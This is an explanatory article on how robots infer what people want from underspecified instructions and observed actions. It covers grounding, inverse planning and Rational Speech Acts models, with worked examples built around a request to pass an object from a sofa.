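# How robots infer what people mean from ambiguous instructions and observed actions

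## What do everyday instructions leave out, and why?

A person who asks a robot for help in the middle of a job seldom spells out the full request. Inferring what the person wants is a problem in robotics with older roots in linguistics and psychology. A robot can use both the explicit message, which is what the person says or writes, and implicit cues, which are evidence outside the words, such as past actions, gaze, gestures and movement. Brawer, Roncone and colleagues (2018) note in *Situated Human-Robot Collaboration* that fluent human teamwork depends on reading implicit cues in context, whereas robots work best from explicit, unequivocal commands.

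Suppose a robot has watched a person put three books in a box, one at a time. She says, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" A book and a coat are on the sofa, and another book is on the table. There are no other coats in the room. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the request. The coat and the book on the table are added here to show the difficulty.

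The robot needs both her words and her actions to work out which object she wants. "From the sofa" rules out the book on the table, but "that" could mean the sofa book or the coat, and a robot can pass either. Her actions suggest that she wants a book, but they fit both books equally well. If she were on her way out of the door, the same sentence would be a request for the coat.

Her goal, meaning what she is trying to achieve overall, is to have all the books in the box. Her intention, meaning what she wants the robot to do in response to this request, is for it to hand over the book on the sofa. Her instruction is ambiguous in the sense that its words fit more than one action the robot could take, even if any human bystander would immediately understand which one she meant.

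### Grounding and the spilled coke

Before a robot can pass anything, it has to link "sofa" to a particular piece of furniture and "pass" to particular arm movements. Roboticists call this grounding. *Collaborative Language Grounding Toward Situated Human-Robot Dialogue* (Chai and Fang, 2016) describes it as connecting human language to the robot's internal representations of the world: what it knows, what it perceives and which actions it controls. Psychologists use the same word for the process by which two speakers keep their shared knowledge up to date (*Grounding in communication*, 1991). In literal instruction following, a robot grounds the words and carries out the instruction without using any evidence about the person's goal.

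That can get a robot a long way. SayCan, which researchers at Google and Everyday Robots built for an office kitchen, is old by now, but its workings are easy to see. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a one-armed mobile robot a set of short skills, each with a text label such as "pick up the sponge". At every step the system computes a score for each skill:

score = P(the skill is a useful next step, given the instruction) × P(the skill succeeds, given the current state)

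A large language model supplies the first factor by rating how well the skill's label continues the conversation. The second factor is an estimate of whether the robot can carry out the skill from its current state. The robot runs the skill with the highest product, adds its label to the text and scores all the options again, until "done" scores highest.

Given "I spilled my coke, can you bring me something to clean it up?", SayCan plans to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it over and stop. If the speaker asks for "a replacement" instead, the robot goes for a coke can, as the project page for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* shows. Choosing the sponge goes beyond the literal meaning of the request, which never mentions one, but the choice of objects made this easy. One of the system's prompts lists the fifteen objects in the scene: eight drinks, six things to eat and a sponge. Wan and colleagues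 call the cleaning request the most ambiguous instruction SayCan solved, and point out that the sponge was the only cleaning tool there.

SayCan did less well on requests that left it more options. Human raters judged 84% of its plans correct and 74% of its executions successful over 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. All 15 plans were correct when the instruction used a loose verb ("restock the rice chips"), but only 10 of 15 were when it used a loose noun ("bring me a fruit"). Ahn and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of options, since the robot had to choose among fifteen objects and five locations but only six verbs.

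The formula can't resolve the sofa request. The robot could succeed at both "pick up the book" and "pick up the coat", so the second factor is the same for each. The first factor depends on the sentence, which fits both. Any difference between the scores would probably come from something incidental, such as how often people pass each other books and coats in the language model's training text. The three books in the box could provide better evidence of what the person meant, but the formula doesn't take into account what the person has been doing. A designer could describe those actions in the prompt, as later systems do, but the robot would then no longer be following instructions literally.

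### The problem in symbols

Wan and colleagues treat the person as part of the environment, with a goal that the robot cannot see. In slightly simplified notation, their model has five parts.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example | Does the robot observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | the person's action history | three books go into the box, one at a time | yes |
| *s* | the current state | a book and a coat on the sofa, a book on the table, three books in the box | yes |
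| *u* | the utterance | "Could you pass that from the sofa?" | yes |
| *g* | the goal | all the books in the box | no |
| *m* | the intention behind the request | hand over the book on the sofa | no |

The history is a sequence of states and actions, *h* = (*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, …), up to the moment when the person stops and speaks. The person's goal *g* produces the actions in *h*. The goal and the current state *s* together lead the person to pick an intention *m*, which produces the utterance *u*. The robot can't observe *g* or *m*, so it has to infer *m* from *h*, *s* and *u*. Literal instruction following amounts to estimating *m* from *s* and *u* alone.

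What makes the history useful is a condition that Wan and colleagues place on *m*: carrying it out must be a useful step towards some unfinished part of *g*. In logical form, the goal says that there is a box *y* such that every book *x* is in *y*. Handing over the coat does nothing for that, so the coat fails the condition. The book on the table meets it, but doesn't fit *u*. (In their full version the person has a larger plan, such as organising a bedroom, and first picks one unfinished part of it to get help with. Boxing the books has only one part, so that layer drops out.)

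The formulation assumes that the robot waits and watches while the person works, then receives one request and cannot ask about it. It also assumes that the person acts sensibly towards her goal throughout. Both assumptions will fail fairly often in a real kitchen or living room, but they isolate the inference. They also raise the question of why she doesn't just say *m* if that is what she wants.

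### Why speakers leave things out

Wan and colleagues, like the earlier paper *HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023), give two reasons why people leave things out of instructions. Speakers assume the listener already knows their goal, and they trade precision against effort. Both papers take the second idea from the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) and the psychologist Herbert Clark (1996).

The assumption about the listener rests on what psychologists call common ground, the things two people both know and know that they both know. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, imagine Anne telling Pierre something about the man he met yesterday. Pierre may have met a dozen men, but he knows that Anne is aware only of his meeting with Jacques, so she must mean Jacques. Similarly, the woman boxing books says "that" because the robot was there while she packed, and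 she assumes it noticed.

As for effort, Grice asks speakers to make their contribution "such as is required, at the stage at which it occurs", which means saying neither too little nor too much. In the sofa case, the saving is tiny, since "the book" is only one word longer than "that". The saving grows when the object is hard to describe or the requests are repeated. *Situated Instruction Following* (Min, Puig and colleagues, 2024) adds that if an assistant demands detailed explanations, people may prefer to do the job themselves.

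### How much people omit

The classic measurement comes from *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986). Eight pairs of Stanford students sat with an opaque screen between partners. Each student had the same twelve cards, which showed abstract tangram figures. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange hers the same way. They could talk as much as they liked, and they did the task six times with the cards reshuffled.

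Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 by the sixth. Speaking turns per figure also fell, from 3.7 to about one. One director began with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended with "the ice skater". Accuracy didn't drop noticeably, and the error rate over the whole experiment was only 2%.

Part of the drop comes from fewer self-corrections rather than omission. Directors corrected themselves 85 times on the first round and 6 times on the last. Practice at describing the same figures probably doesn't explain the whole drop either. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite an earlier finding by Krauss and Weinheimer that speakers shortened their descriptions only when the listener could talk back. That fits Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's own account, in which the two partners minimise their joint effort. The short phrase works because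 the matcher has already accepted a longer one, so a stranger who heard only "the ice skater" in round six would have much more trouble identifying the figure.

People also leave things out when they share no history with the listener. In *Natural Language Instructions for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, Scalise, Li and colleagues (2018) showed 120 online participants pictures of a table with fifteen coloured blocks on it and a silhouetted figure on the far side. A red arrow marked one block, and participants wrote an instruction telling the figure, who could not see the arrow, to pick up that block. The study used 28 scenes. Some participants read that the figure was a person, and others that it was a robot.

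Li, Scalise and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial References and Perspective in Natural Language Instructions for Collaborative Manipulation*, analysed 1,400 of the instructions. Of these, 492 fitted more than one block, which is about 35% (the paper prints 36.1%). In 454, the writer relied on a point of view without saying whose, as in "to the left of the yellow block", which means opposite things from opposite sides of a table. Writers who thought they were addressing a robot averaged 14.4 words per instruction, against 14.9 for a human partner, which was not a statistically significant difference. They also took the partner's point of view less often, in 20.6% of instructions against 28.1%.

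Li and colleagues then asked 356 new participants to click on the block they thought each instruction meant. Even though people are very good at this kind of task, they often chose the wrong block. They were right 80% of the time when the instruction didn't depend on a point of view ("closest to you"), but only 62% of the time when it did and didn't say whose. When the instruction stated the partner's point of view, accuracy was only slightly higher, at 66%.

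The 35% figure probably overestimates real confusion, because the coders allowed no inference. For example, they counted "surrounded by three blocks" as potentially ambiguous because it might mean partly or fully surrounded. Still, the readers' mistakes show that many of the gaps were real.

These two experiments measure rather different behaviour. The tangram pairs dropped words that earlier conversation had made unnecessary. The block writers had time to type their instructions and shared only the picture with their listener, but they still left things out, probably because a block with an arrow over it looks obvious to the person who can see the arrow. A robot in a home should expect both kinds of omission. It can fill in words that earlier conversation made unnecessary if it followed that conversation, but a detail the speaker overlooked may leave it nothing to work with. Both experiments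 are good evidence that people omit information, but neither gave the listener any actions to watch, so they don't show how well a partner can recover that information from what people do.

### What goes missing, and what could fill it

Instructions sometimes don't specify which object the speaker wants. In *HandMeThat*, a set of simulated household tasks, a person carries fruit from the fridge to the countertop and asks for "that one on the table". She wants the knife, to slice the fruit. Even when the speaker names the object, the request can be ambiguous. Min and colleagues point out that "Can you bring me a cup?" probably means a dirty cup when the speaker is pulling on rubber gloves at the kitchen sink, and a clean one when she is standing at the bathroom sink. A robot can infer which object the person means from what she has been doing, or from where she looks or points. Pointing alone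 might be enough for the sofa request if the coat and the book are far enough apart.

Some choices of object depend on taste, which a robot may be unable to infer from a single task. It might instead learn which mug someone likes for tea over several weeks of breakfasts. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of 500 ambiguous kitchen instructions, each paired with a clear version, treats human preference as a separate type of ambiguity.

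A missing quantity is easier to overlook, as in "Bring me some snacks." Two of SayCan's prompts include that request as a worked example, and both answer it with two items. The language model therefore had a number to copy, but SayCan's designers had chosen it without reference to the person asking. The number of people in the room or plates on the table would be a better cue.

When an instruction leaves out a place, the best cue may come after the person has spoken. Min and colleagues describe a speaker who says "Bring me the cup. I will be in the bathroom" in a house with several bathrooms, and then starts walking. A robot that decides as soon as she stops speaking has to guess which bathroom she means, but if it waits a moment or follows her, it will see which door she takes. The formulation above doesn't quite fit this case, because it ends the history *h* when the person speaks. Here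 the robot needs to keep watching, and where it chooses to go affects what it will see.

Everyday instructions also leave out steps. Another of SayCan's worked examples is "restock orange juice into the drawer", and its answer includes opening the drawer first and closing it afterwards. A robot can infer those steps from the state of the room, since a shut drawer has to be opened and most people want it shut again. The boxing example contains a harder case. Once the sofa book is in the box, only the book on the table is left. It is part of the goal, but the request did not mention it. Her actions so far suggest that she will want it next. A robot could be right about that and still be wrong to fetch the book, if she has put it aside to read on the train.

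## What can a robot learn from watching a person act?

Before the woman boxing books says anything, the robot has watched her put three of them in the box when she could have picked up the coat each time. Someone who wanted only the books boxed would leave the coat alone, while someone packing books and clothes might take either, so three books in a row are some evidence for the narrower goal. Inverse planning turns this reasoning into a calculation. It reverses ordinary planning, which finds actions that would achieve a given goal, by starting from the observed actions and inferring which goal would make them sensible.

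The calculation has four steps:

1. List the goals the person might have and give each one a prior probability.
2. For each goal, work out the cost of every action open to the person. The cost includes the effort of the action itself and the cheapest way of finishing the job afterwards.
3. Turn the costs into probabilities by assuming that the person usually, but not always, picks a cheap action.
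4. After each observed action, multiply every goal's probability by the probability of that action under that goal, then rescale so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and the result is the posterior.

Most researchers use the Boltzmann form for the third step, which borrows its formula from statistical physics. An action's probability is proportional to exp(−β × cost), so for an action *a* in state *s* under goal *g*:

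P(*a* | *s*, *g*) = exp(−β × cost of *a*) / sum of exp(−β × cost) over all available actions

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the most efficient action for her goal. At β = 0 she chooses at random, so her actions carry no information about her goal. At a very high β she almost never acts inefficiently, so a single action that would be inefficient for a particular goal can rule that goal out.

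### Three books, without the words

Suppose the robot considers two goals, "box the books" and "pack books and clothes", and gives each a prior of 0.5. Let β be 1. An item that the goal requires adds no penalty, and an unneeded item adds a penalty of 3. These numbers are made up for illustration.

If she is boxing only books, the coat gets a weight of exp(−3), or about 0.05, and a book gets a weight of 1, so she picks a book with probability 1/(1 + exp(−3)), or about 0.953. If she is packing both, neither item is wasteful, so she picks a book with probability 0.5. After she picks one book, the probability of "box the books" rises from 0.5 to 0.953/(0.953 + 0.5), or about 0.66. It rises to 0.78 after the second book and 0.87 after the third.

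The table shows how the answer changes with β. Its last column supposes that she picks up the coat after the third book.

| β | Chance of a book under "box the books" | "Box the books" after three books | After three books and the coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.89 | 0.04 |

Raising β above 1 barely changes the result after three books, because someone packing both would still pick three books in a row by chance one time in eight, whatever the value of β. β matters far more once she does something that doesn't fit a possible goal. At β = 2, seeing her pick the coat nearly rules out "box the books", while at β = 0.5 the robot would treat it as a probable slip.

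The 0.87 also depends on how the designer describes her options. The calculation treats each choice as "a book or the coat". If the designer instead treats it as a choice among individual objects, she starts with five books and one coat, so someone packing both would usually pick a book anyway. Seeing her pick three books then raises the probability of "box the books" only to about 0.66.

### Do people reason this way?

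The best-known test is in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009). Participants watched a small circle, which they were told was an alien, move through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. When the animation stopped partway, they rated how likely each goal was. In the model, the penalty for a path depends mostly on its length.

Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the alien walked around the wall, participants thought it was less likely to be heading for the goal that was quicker to reach through the gap. When the wall had no gap and the alien took the same path, they thought that goal was about as likely as the one in the opposite corner. Participants therefore considered what the alien could have done but didn't, as inverse planning requires.

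Baker and colleagues compared three inverse planning models with a simple rule that uses only the latest move. The figures below are correlations between each model's output and participants' average ratings, corrected for overfitting.

| Model | Rating the goal partway (16 people) | Rating an earlier goal in hindsight (16 people) | Predicting a path from a new start (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
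| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal can include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The high correlations are good evidence that people do something like inverse planning, but no single model did best in all three experiments. The latest-move rule also came close in the first two. It failed mainly on a small set of trials where the last few steps fitted two goals equally well and only the earlier path distinguished them. A robot that sees the woman standing by the box with empty hands is in roughly the same position. The experiments measure agreement with human observers, but a robot needs to be right about the person's actual goal.

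*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, November 2026) extends the method from a circle in a maze to agents with bodies that handle physical objects. Its model, GenEA, searches for plans at three levels. It picks a symbolic action such as "pick up the red block", works out a slightly noisy movement that would carry it out, and then runs a physics simulation to predict which objects would fall over. A plan's probability follows the Boltzmann form, falling exponentially as the kinetic energy of its movements increases.

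In the first experiment, 60 people saw a hand grasping one or two blocks in a small structure and judged which of two finished structures the builder wanted. In other trials, they saw the finished structure and judged which action came first. GenEA's outputs correlated with their judgments at 0.88. A second group of 60 judged whether a builder had used one hand or two (0.93), and a third judged how hard an obstacle course would be to cross (0.91). A version without the physics simulation did worse in all three, partly because it cannot represent a plan in which the builder pulls out one block and lets gravity put the others in place.

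Shah and colleagues also report that GenEA matched people better than ChatGPT 5 did, though that model was well behind the newest ones by November 2026. A bigger obstacle to using GenEA on a robot is that it needs a description of every block's position and can't start from camera images. In the goal trials, it also chose between only two possible goals.

The woman's physical effort could strengthen the robot's evidence about the books. Suppose the coat is beside her and the nearest book is across the room, so fetching the book takes 1 extra unit of effort. If she walks past the coat to fetch the book, that one trip raises the probability of "box the books" from 0.5 to 0.77, compared with 0.66 when both are equally close.

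### Helping after watching

A robot that infers the same goals as human observers may still be unable to use them to help. *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) tested this in simulated apartments. An AI helper, Bob, watches a simulated person, Alice, do a household task once. Bob then joins her in a different apartment and must help her reach the same goal as fast as possible, without instructions. A goal consists of two to eight conditions, such as two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. The training set had 1,011 tasks, and each of the two test sets had 100.

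Bob inferred the goal with a trained neural network, so the experiment tests watching in general rather than inverse planning. On single-activity tasks, 85% of the conditions the network inferred were correct, and it identified 96% of the true conditions. When it was given only the last moment of the demonstration, those figures fell to 79% and 75%. When it was given a list of Alice's actions instead of the changing state of the room, both rose to 99%. In this setting, then, a robot that could reliably recognise Alice's actions would have very little trouble inferring her goal.

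The results were much worse when Alice combined two activities, such as washing dishes and putting away groceries. Precision fell to 68% and recall to 64%. Bob's help made Alice about 21% faster on average, but she finished only 88.6% of these tasks within the time limit, compared with 95.4% when she worked alone. When Bob's goals were chosen at random, he often undid her work, and the two came into conflict in 40% of episodes.

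In *Watch-And-Help*, twelve real people also took Alice's place in 90 trials. The helpers ranked in the same order, but people coped better than the simulated Alice with a helper that had the wrong goal. They noticed the conflict and did other parts of the job first. Because people work around a helper that misreads them, trials with people may understate the harm it does.

In the challenge, Bob has an advantage over the robot by the sofa because he sees the whole task before he has to do anything, while the robot has seen only part of one. *NOPA* (2023) removes this advantage in an online version of the challenge, where the helper has to infer the goal while helping. It may be unsure which objects the person needs, how many, and where they should go.

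### Early steps that fit many goals

An action that is equally likely under two goals doesn't help a robot tell which one a person has, because it multiplies the probability of both by the same number. Such actions are common at the start of a task. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, give the examples of pancakes and muffins, which both begin with mixing batter, and of a chair and a stool, which have similar assembly steps. They propose having the robot steer the person towards a choice that would reveal the goal.

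*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) objects that when goal inference has to consider a long list of goals, the robot may become confident only when the job is nearly over. It adds that such methods usually ignore habits. A robot that uses the same prior for everyone can't predict from the time of day that a particular person is about to make her 8 a.m. coffee.

A personal prior would help with both problems, but it can also slow the robot's inference. If the woman has packed clothes along with her books on four of the last five occasions, the robot might start by giving "box the books" a probability of 0.2. Seeing her pack three books would then raise that probability only to 0.63.

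### Mistakes and changes of mind

The Boltzmann model allows for slips because it gives every action some probability, but it handles bad planning less well. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed people a character in a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors. Each key worked only once. In one animation, the character used a key on the first door to the red gem, then found a second locked door and had no way to get another key.

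Observers recognised that the character wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. The Boltzmann model instead lowered the red gem's probability at that moment. It assumes that the character has worked out the consequences of every move in advance, and such a character would never have wasted the key if it wanted the red gem. The model therefore shifted probability to the yellow gem, the only one still within reach.

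Alanqary and colleagues replaced the perfect planner with one that plans a limited number of steps ahead, acts, then plans again. They also let the character occasionally take an unintended action. In a second experiment, a character stacked lettered blocks to spell a word, and they added temporary confusion about the goal to the model. After the character spelled "paer", people were confident that the word was "pear", while the Boltzmann model rated "reap" more likely because it took fewer moves to reach. The new model's correlation with human judgments was 0.87 in the maze (18 people) and 0.86 with the blocks (27 people).

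It wasn't better on every kind of mistake. In the maze, simpler models did slightly better when the character took only a few false steps. With the blocks, the plain Boltzmann model also did well on planning mistakes, probably because the character corrected them within a move or two. For a job like boxing books, where most errors are easy to undo, the plain model may be good enough.

A person who acts sensibly may also change her mind. The fixed-goal model in the maze experiments could explain a change of direction only as noise, so it needed a low β to fit people's ratings. The changing-goal model includes a probability that the goal switches after each action, so it gives older evidence less weight.

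Allowing for a change of goal makes the robot less sure of the woman's goal while she acts consistently, but quicker to notice when she switches. Suppose there is a 25% chance after each item that she switches to the other goal. After three books, the probability of "box the books" rises only to 0.75, compared with 0.87 if she can't switch. If she picks up the coat next, the probability falls to 0.14, compared with 0.40.

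### Goals missing from the list

These calculations all divide probability among goals that somebody listed in advance. If the woman is sorting out things to sell, neither "box the books" nor "pack books and clothes" is right, but the two probabilities will still add up to one. Watching her longer can make the robot more confident in a wrong goal.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, and the robot adds some help when it can tell what she is trying to do. A large language model uses a description of the scene and a record of earlier goals to keep proposing new ones, such as "open the oven". The robot works out how it would move for each goal and raises the probability of goals whose movements match the joystick input. It starts to help when one goal's probability passes 0.8. If the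 joystick movements conflict with every goal on the list, it leaves the person in full control.

Twelve people tried the system on tabletop tasks, and eleven preferred it to the three alternatives, one of which was steering without help. In a scene where the robot had no prepared skills, they completed every task by the third attempt, compared with about 67% with a rival method. However, they repeated that scene only with the new system, so practice may explain part of the gap. Success rates and total times were similar to those for unaided steering, but people spent less time using the joystick.

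This improves on a fixed list of goals, but a joystick gives the robot unusually good evidence. The person pushes it to direct the arm, and she pushes back at once if the arm goes the wrong way. Someone packing a box gives no such signal, so the robot would probably take longer to discover that the right goal is missing, although it could still watch for actions that are improbable under every goal it is considering.

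### Which part of the goal?

Even a robot that correctly infers a person's goal may not know what the person wants next. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who puts three plates on a table and then asks for the forks and knives. The plates suggest how many of each to bring, but without the request, an assistant couldn't tell from them that it should fetch cutlery before glasses. The paper uses inference from actions alone as a baseline for a system that also takes in words.

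To predict the woman's next item, the robot can average its predictions under both goals, weighting each by the goal's posterior probability. If it treats the two remaining books as equally likely, each gets a probability of about 0.45, and the coat gets 0.10. If the robot were certain that she is boxing only books, it would give the coat a lower probability but still couldn't tell which book she will take next.

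A helper that chooses its own tasks can still be useful when two objects seem equally likely to be the one a person wants. In the *Watch-And-Help* experiments, the best helper without full knowledge of the apartment knew Alice's true goal. It predicted her plan so that it could do the parts she wasn't about to do herself. A helper like that could fetch either book, but the woman by the box wants to be handed a particular one.

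## What does a speaker's choice of words reveal?

Suppose the robot arrives just before the woman speaks and sees none of the packing. When she asks, "Could you pass that from the sofa?", she could mean the coat or the book on the sofa. The robot can still use the fact that she could have phrased the request differently. Linguists call it pragmatic inference when a listener works out what a speaker means from the words, the context and the reasons for choosing those words.

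The best-known mathematical version is the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model, which Frank and Goodman set out in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012). It works much like inverse planning, except that the action it explains is an utterance.

### A listener, a speaker and another listener

RSA is a chain of three roles. The first is an imaginary literal listener, who knows what the words mean but doesn't ask why the speaker chose them. The second is a speaker, who picks a phrase by weighing how well it would guide the literal listener against how long it is. The third is a pragmatic listener, the robot's role, who hears the phrase and infers what such a speaker probably wanted.

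Literal listener: L₀(*m* | *u*) ∝ fit(*u*, *m*) × P(*m*)

Speaker: S(*u* | *m*) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(*m* | *u*) − c(*u*)])

Pragmatic listener: L₁(*m* | *u*) ∝ S(*u* | *m*) × P(*m*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so each line still needs rescaling until its probabilities add up to one. As before, *m* is the speaker's intention (here, the object she wants) and *u* is the utterance. The other symbols are:

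- P(*m*) is the prior probability of each intention.
- fit(*u*, *m*) is 1 if the words are true of the object and 0 if they are not.
- c(*u*) is the cost of the utterance, usually its length.
- α is the speaker's rationality. It does the same job as β in inverse planning.

The term log L₀(*m* | *u*) measures how informative the phrase is. It is 0 when the literal listener is certain to pick the right object, and it becomes more negative as that choice becomes less likely.

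### The coat has a short name

In the sofa example, the coat, the sofa book and the table book have equal priors, and the woman chooses among four phrases. Each descriptor carries a penalty of 1, so "the book on the sofa" has a penalty of 2 and the other phrases have a penalty of 1. Her rationality parameter is 2. Wan and colleagues chose these settings for the simulated speaker in *HandMeThat*.

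If she wants the coat, "from the sofa" gives the literal listener a 0.5 chance of picking it, so the phrase gets a weight of exp(2 × [log 0.5 − 1]), or about 0.034. "The coat" raises that chance to 1 and has the same penalty of 1, so its weight is exp(2 × [0 − 1]), or about 0.135. She therefore says "from the sofa" with probability 0.034/(0.034 + 0.135), or 0.20. The table shows the results for all three objects.

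| Phrase | What the literal listener picks | If she wants the coat | If she wants the sofa book | If she wants the table book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "from the sofa" | coat or sofa book, 0.5 each | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0 |
| "the coat" | coat | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| "the book" | either book, 0.5 each | 0 | 0.39 | 1 |
| "the book on the sofa" | sofa book | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

When the robot hears "from the sofa", it gives the sofa book a probability of 0.39/(0.39 + 0.20), or about 0.66, while a literal listener would give it 0.50. The book is the likelier meaning because someone who wanted the only coat in the room could have said "the coat". "The book" could also mean the one on the table, so someone who wants the sofa book has more reason to use a vague phrase.

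The result depends heavily on the assumption that words are costly. The next table shows the probability of the sofa book for different settings.

| Speaker's rationality (α) | Each descriptor costs 1 | Descriptors cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.49 |

If words take no effort to say, the probability that the speaker wants the sofa book never rises above one half, however rational the speaker is. A speaker who wanted it would have no reason to avoid saying "the book on the sofa", so hearing "from the sofa" is slightly better evidence for the coat.

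The list of phrases matters just as much. If the designer forgets to include "the coat", a person who wants the coat can say only "from the sofa", and the sofa book's probability falls from 0.66 to 0.28. Adding a bare "that" to the original list, with no descriptors and no penalty, lowers the probability to 0.59. In a real room, the robot has no list of everything a person might have said. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) uses language models to propose the alternatives, and notes that the process depends crucially on getting a proper set of them.

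### Do listeners reason like this?

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people recruited online. Each person saw three objects that differed in two features, such as colour and shape. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object. A second group read one word, such as "blue", and bet on which object the speaker meant. A third group made the same bet about a word they didn't know, and their answers supplied the model's prior.

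A display shows a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. Like the coat, the blue circle has a short name that nothing else shares. A speaker who wanted it could have said "circle", so "blue" more likely means the blue square. With equal priors, the model gives the blue square a probability of 0.6.

The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the bets about speakers and at 0.99 with the bets about listeners. Some of those cases were easy because the word fitted only one object or didn't fit an object at all. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation for listeners was still high, at 0.87.

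This is good evidence for the informativeness part of the model, but it doesn't test the cost of words. The supplement to Frank and Goodman's paper treats cost as constant and leaves its role to future work. Speakers in the experiment could use only one word, which has the same effect as a very large penalty on longer phrases. If the woman couldn't say "the book on the sofa", the sofa book would get 0.71 without any penalty for length.

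People also reason this way about choices that involve no words. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026), 60 people placed identical-looking keys on trays in a simple maze to help a later player work out which key opened which door. Another 50 people then judged from the layouts what each key opened. The predictions of a literal model, based on the assumption that keys open nearby doors, correlated with these judgments at 0.906. The predictions of a pragmatic model, which also accounted for why a helpful designer would have chosen that tray, correlated only slightly better, at 0.949.

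The average gain is small, but the differences are larger in some mazes. In one, the key was equally far from two doors, so the literal model gave each a probability of about 0.5, while people were around 90% sure of one of them. The sofa request is also a tie when taken literally. Pragmatic inference may help a robot only a little on most requests, but much more on the few where the literal meaning fits two options equally well.

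### From single words to routes

*Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (Fried, Andreas and Klein, 2017) extended the idea from choosing among three objects to following whole routes through a building, which is much harder. In one of the virtual hallways, the instruction was to walk along the blue carpet "and you pass two objects". An ordinary trained model walked all the way to a sofa, passing two objects on the way. The pragmatic version stopped earlier, because a person who wanted the longer route would probably have said "go to the sofa".

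Their system couldn't consider every possible route, so a trained listener model first proposed up to 40. A trained speaker model then estimated how likely a person would be to describe each route in the instruction's words, and the system picked the route with the best combined score from the two models. Accuracy in the hallways rose by 3 to 5 percentage points for single sentences and by 9 to 11 for longer directions, where an early mistake can make every later step wrong. On three other tasks, which involved moving objects or mixing coloured liquids, the gains were only 0 to 2.3 points.

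On one version of the single-sentence task, ten listeners and ten speakers together reached 71.6%, while twenty listeners reached 68.5%, so the improvement didn't come just from using more models. Fried and colleagues' neural networks are long out of date, but their choice to train the speaker on instructions that people had written is still useful, because it avoids assuming that people are economical with words.

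### People say more than they need to

That assumption is doubtful. Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira (2006), in *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?*, asked ten students to tell a partner how to move objects around. When there were two apples, the students said which one they meant on 98% of trials. When there was only one, they still added a description, such as "the apple on the towel", on 30% of trials. The experimenters had told them that the partner's objects might be laid out differently, so some may have added detail to be safe.

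Listeners didn't seem to mind needless descriptions. In a follow-up, people rated instructions from 1 to 5, and those with a needless description averaged 4.2 to 4.4, compared with 4.6 to 4.7 for concise ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But eye tracking showed that needless descriptions led to eye movements that Engelhardt and colleagues interpret as signs of confusion. The sentences had the form "Put the apple on the towel in the box", though, and that grammar alone could briefly mislead a listener.

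Davies and Katsos (2013), in *Are speakers and listeners 'only moderately Gricean'?*, replied with experiments in which both speakers and listeners were sensitive to excess information, and they attributed the earlier result to other pragmatic factors. Engelhardt (2013), in *Are listeners 'fully' Gricean?*, answered that Davies and Katsos had read a much stronger position into the original paper than its authors intended. Neither side disputes that speakers avoid giving too little information more reliably than they avoid giving too much.

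Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, defend the rational speaker differently. They let words fit an object to a degree, because people may disagree about what counts as small, whereas in basic RSA a word either fits or doesn't. Suppose a table holds a small blue pin, a big blue pin and a big red pin. In basic RSA, "the small pin" is enough to identify the first one, so adding "blue" only wastes effort. If "small" fits only to a degree, adding "blue" can help the listener rule out the red pin.

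As an example, they suppose that "small" fits the small pin to degree 0.8 and each big pin to degree 0.2, and that colour words are almost perfectly reliable. Under their formula, a literal listener who hears "small" picks the right pin with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 0.67. "Small blue" raises this to 0.80 because it nearly eliminates the big red pin, so the extra word helps a listener who might misjudge size. (The paper's table lists 0.48 and 0.50 instead, apparently because it applies an exponential before rescaling.)

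Degen and colleagues compared the model with 2,076 descriptions that people typed to a partner in an online game. Speakers mentioned colour needlessly much more often than size, and did so more often when the objects varied more in colour. The model's predictions correlated with the average for each condition at 0.99, although the model had five numbers that could be adjusted to fit the data. The correlation was 0.85 when the results were broken down by individual item.

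In the fitted model, the best estimates of the penalty for an extra word were 0.03 for colour and 0.02 for size, and Degen and colleagues conclude that the data don't justify including a penalty. Without one, the probability of the book in the sofa example falls from 0.66 to 0.45, and the argument that she could have said "the coat" no longer favours the book.

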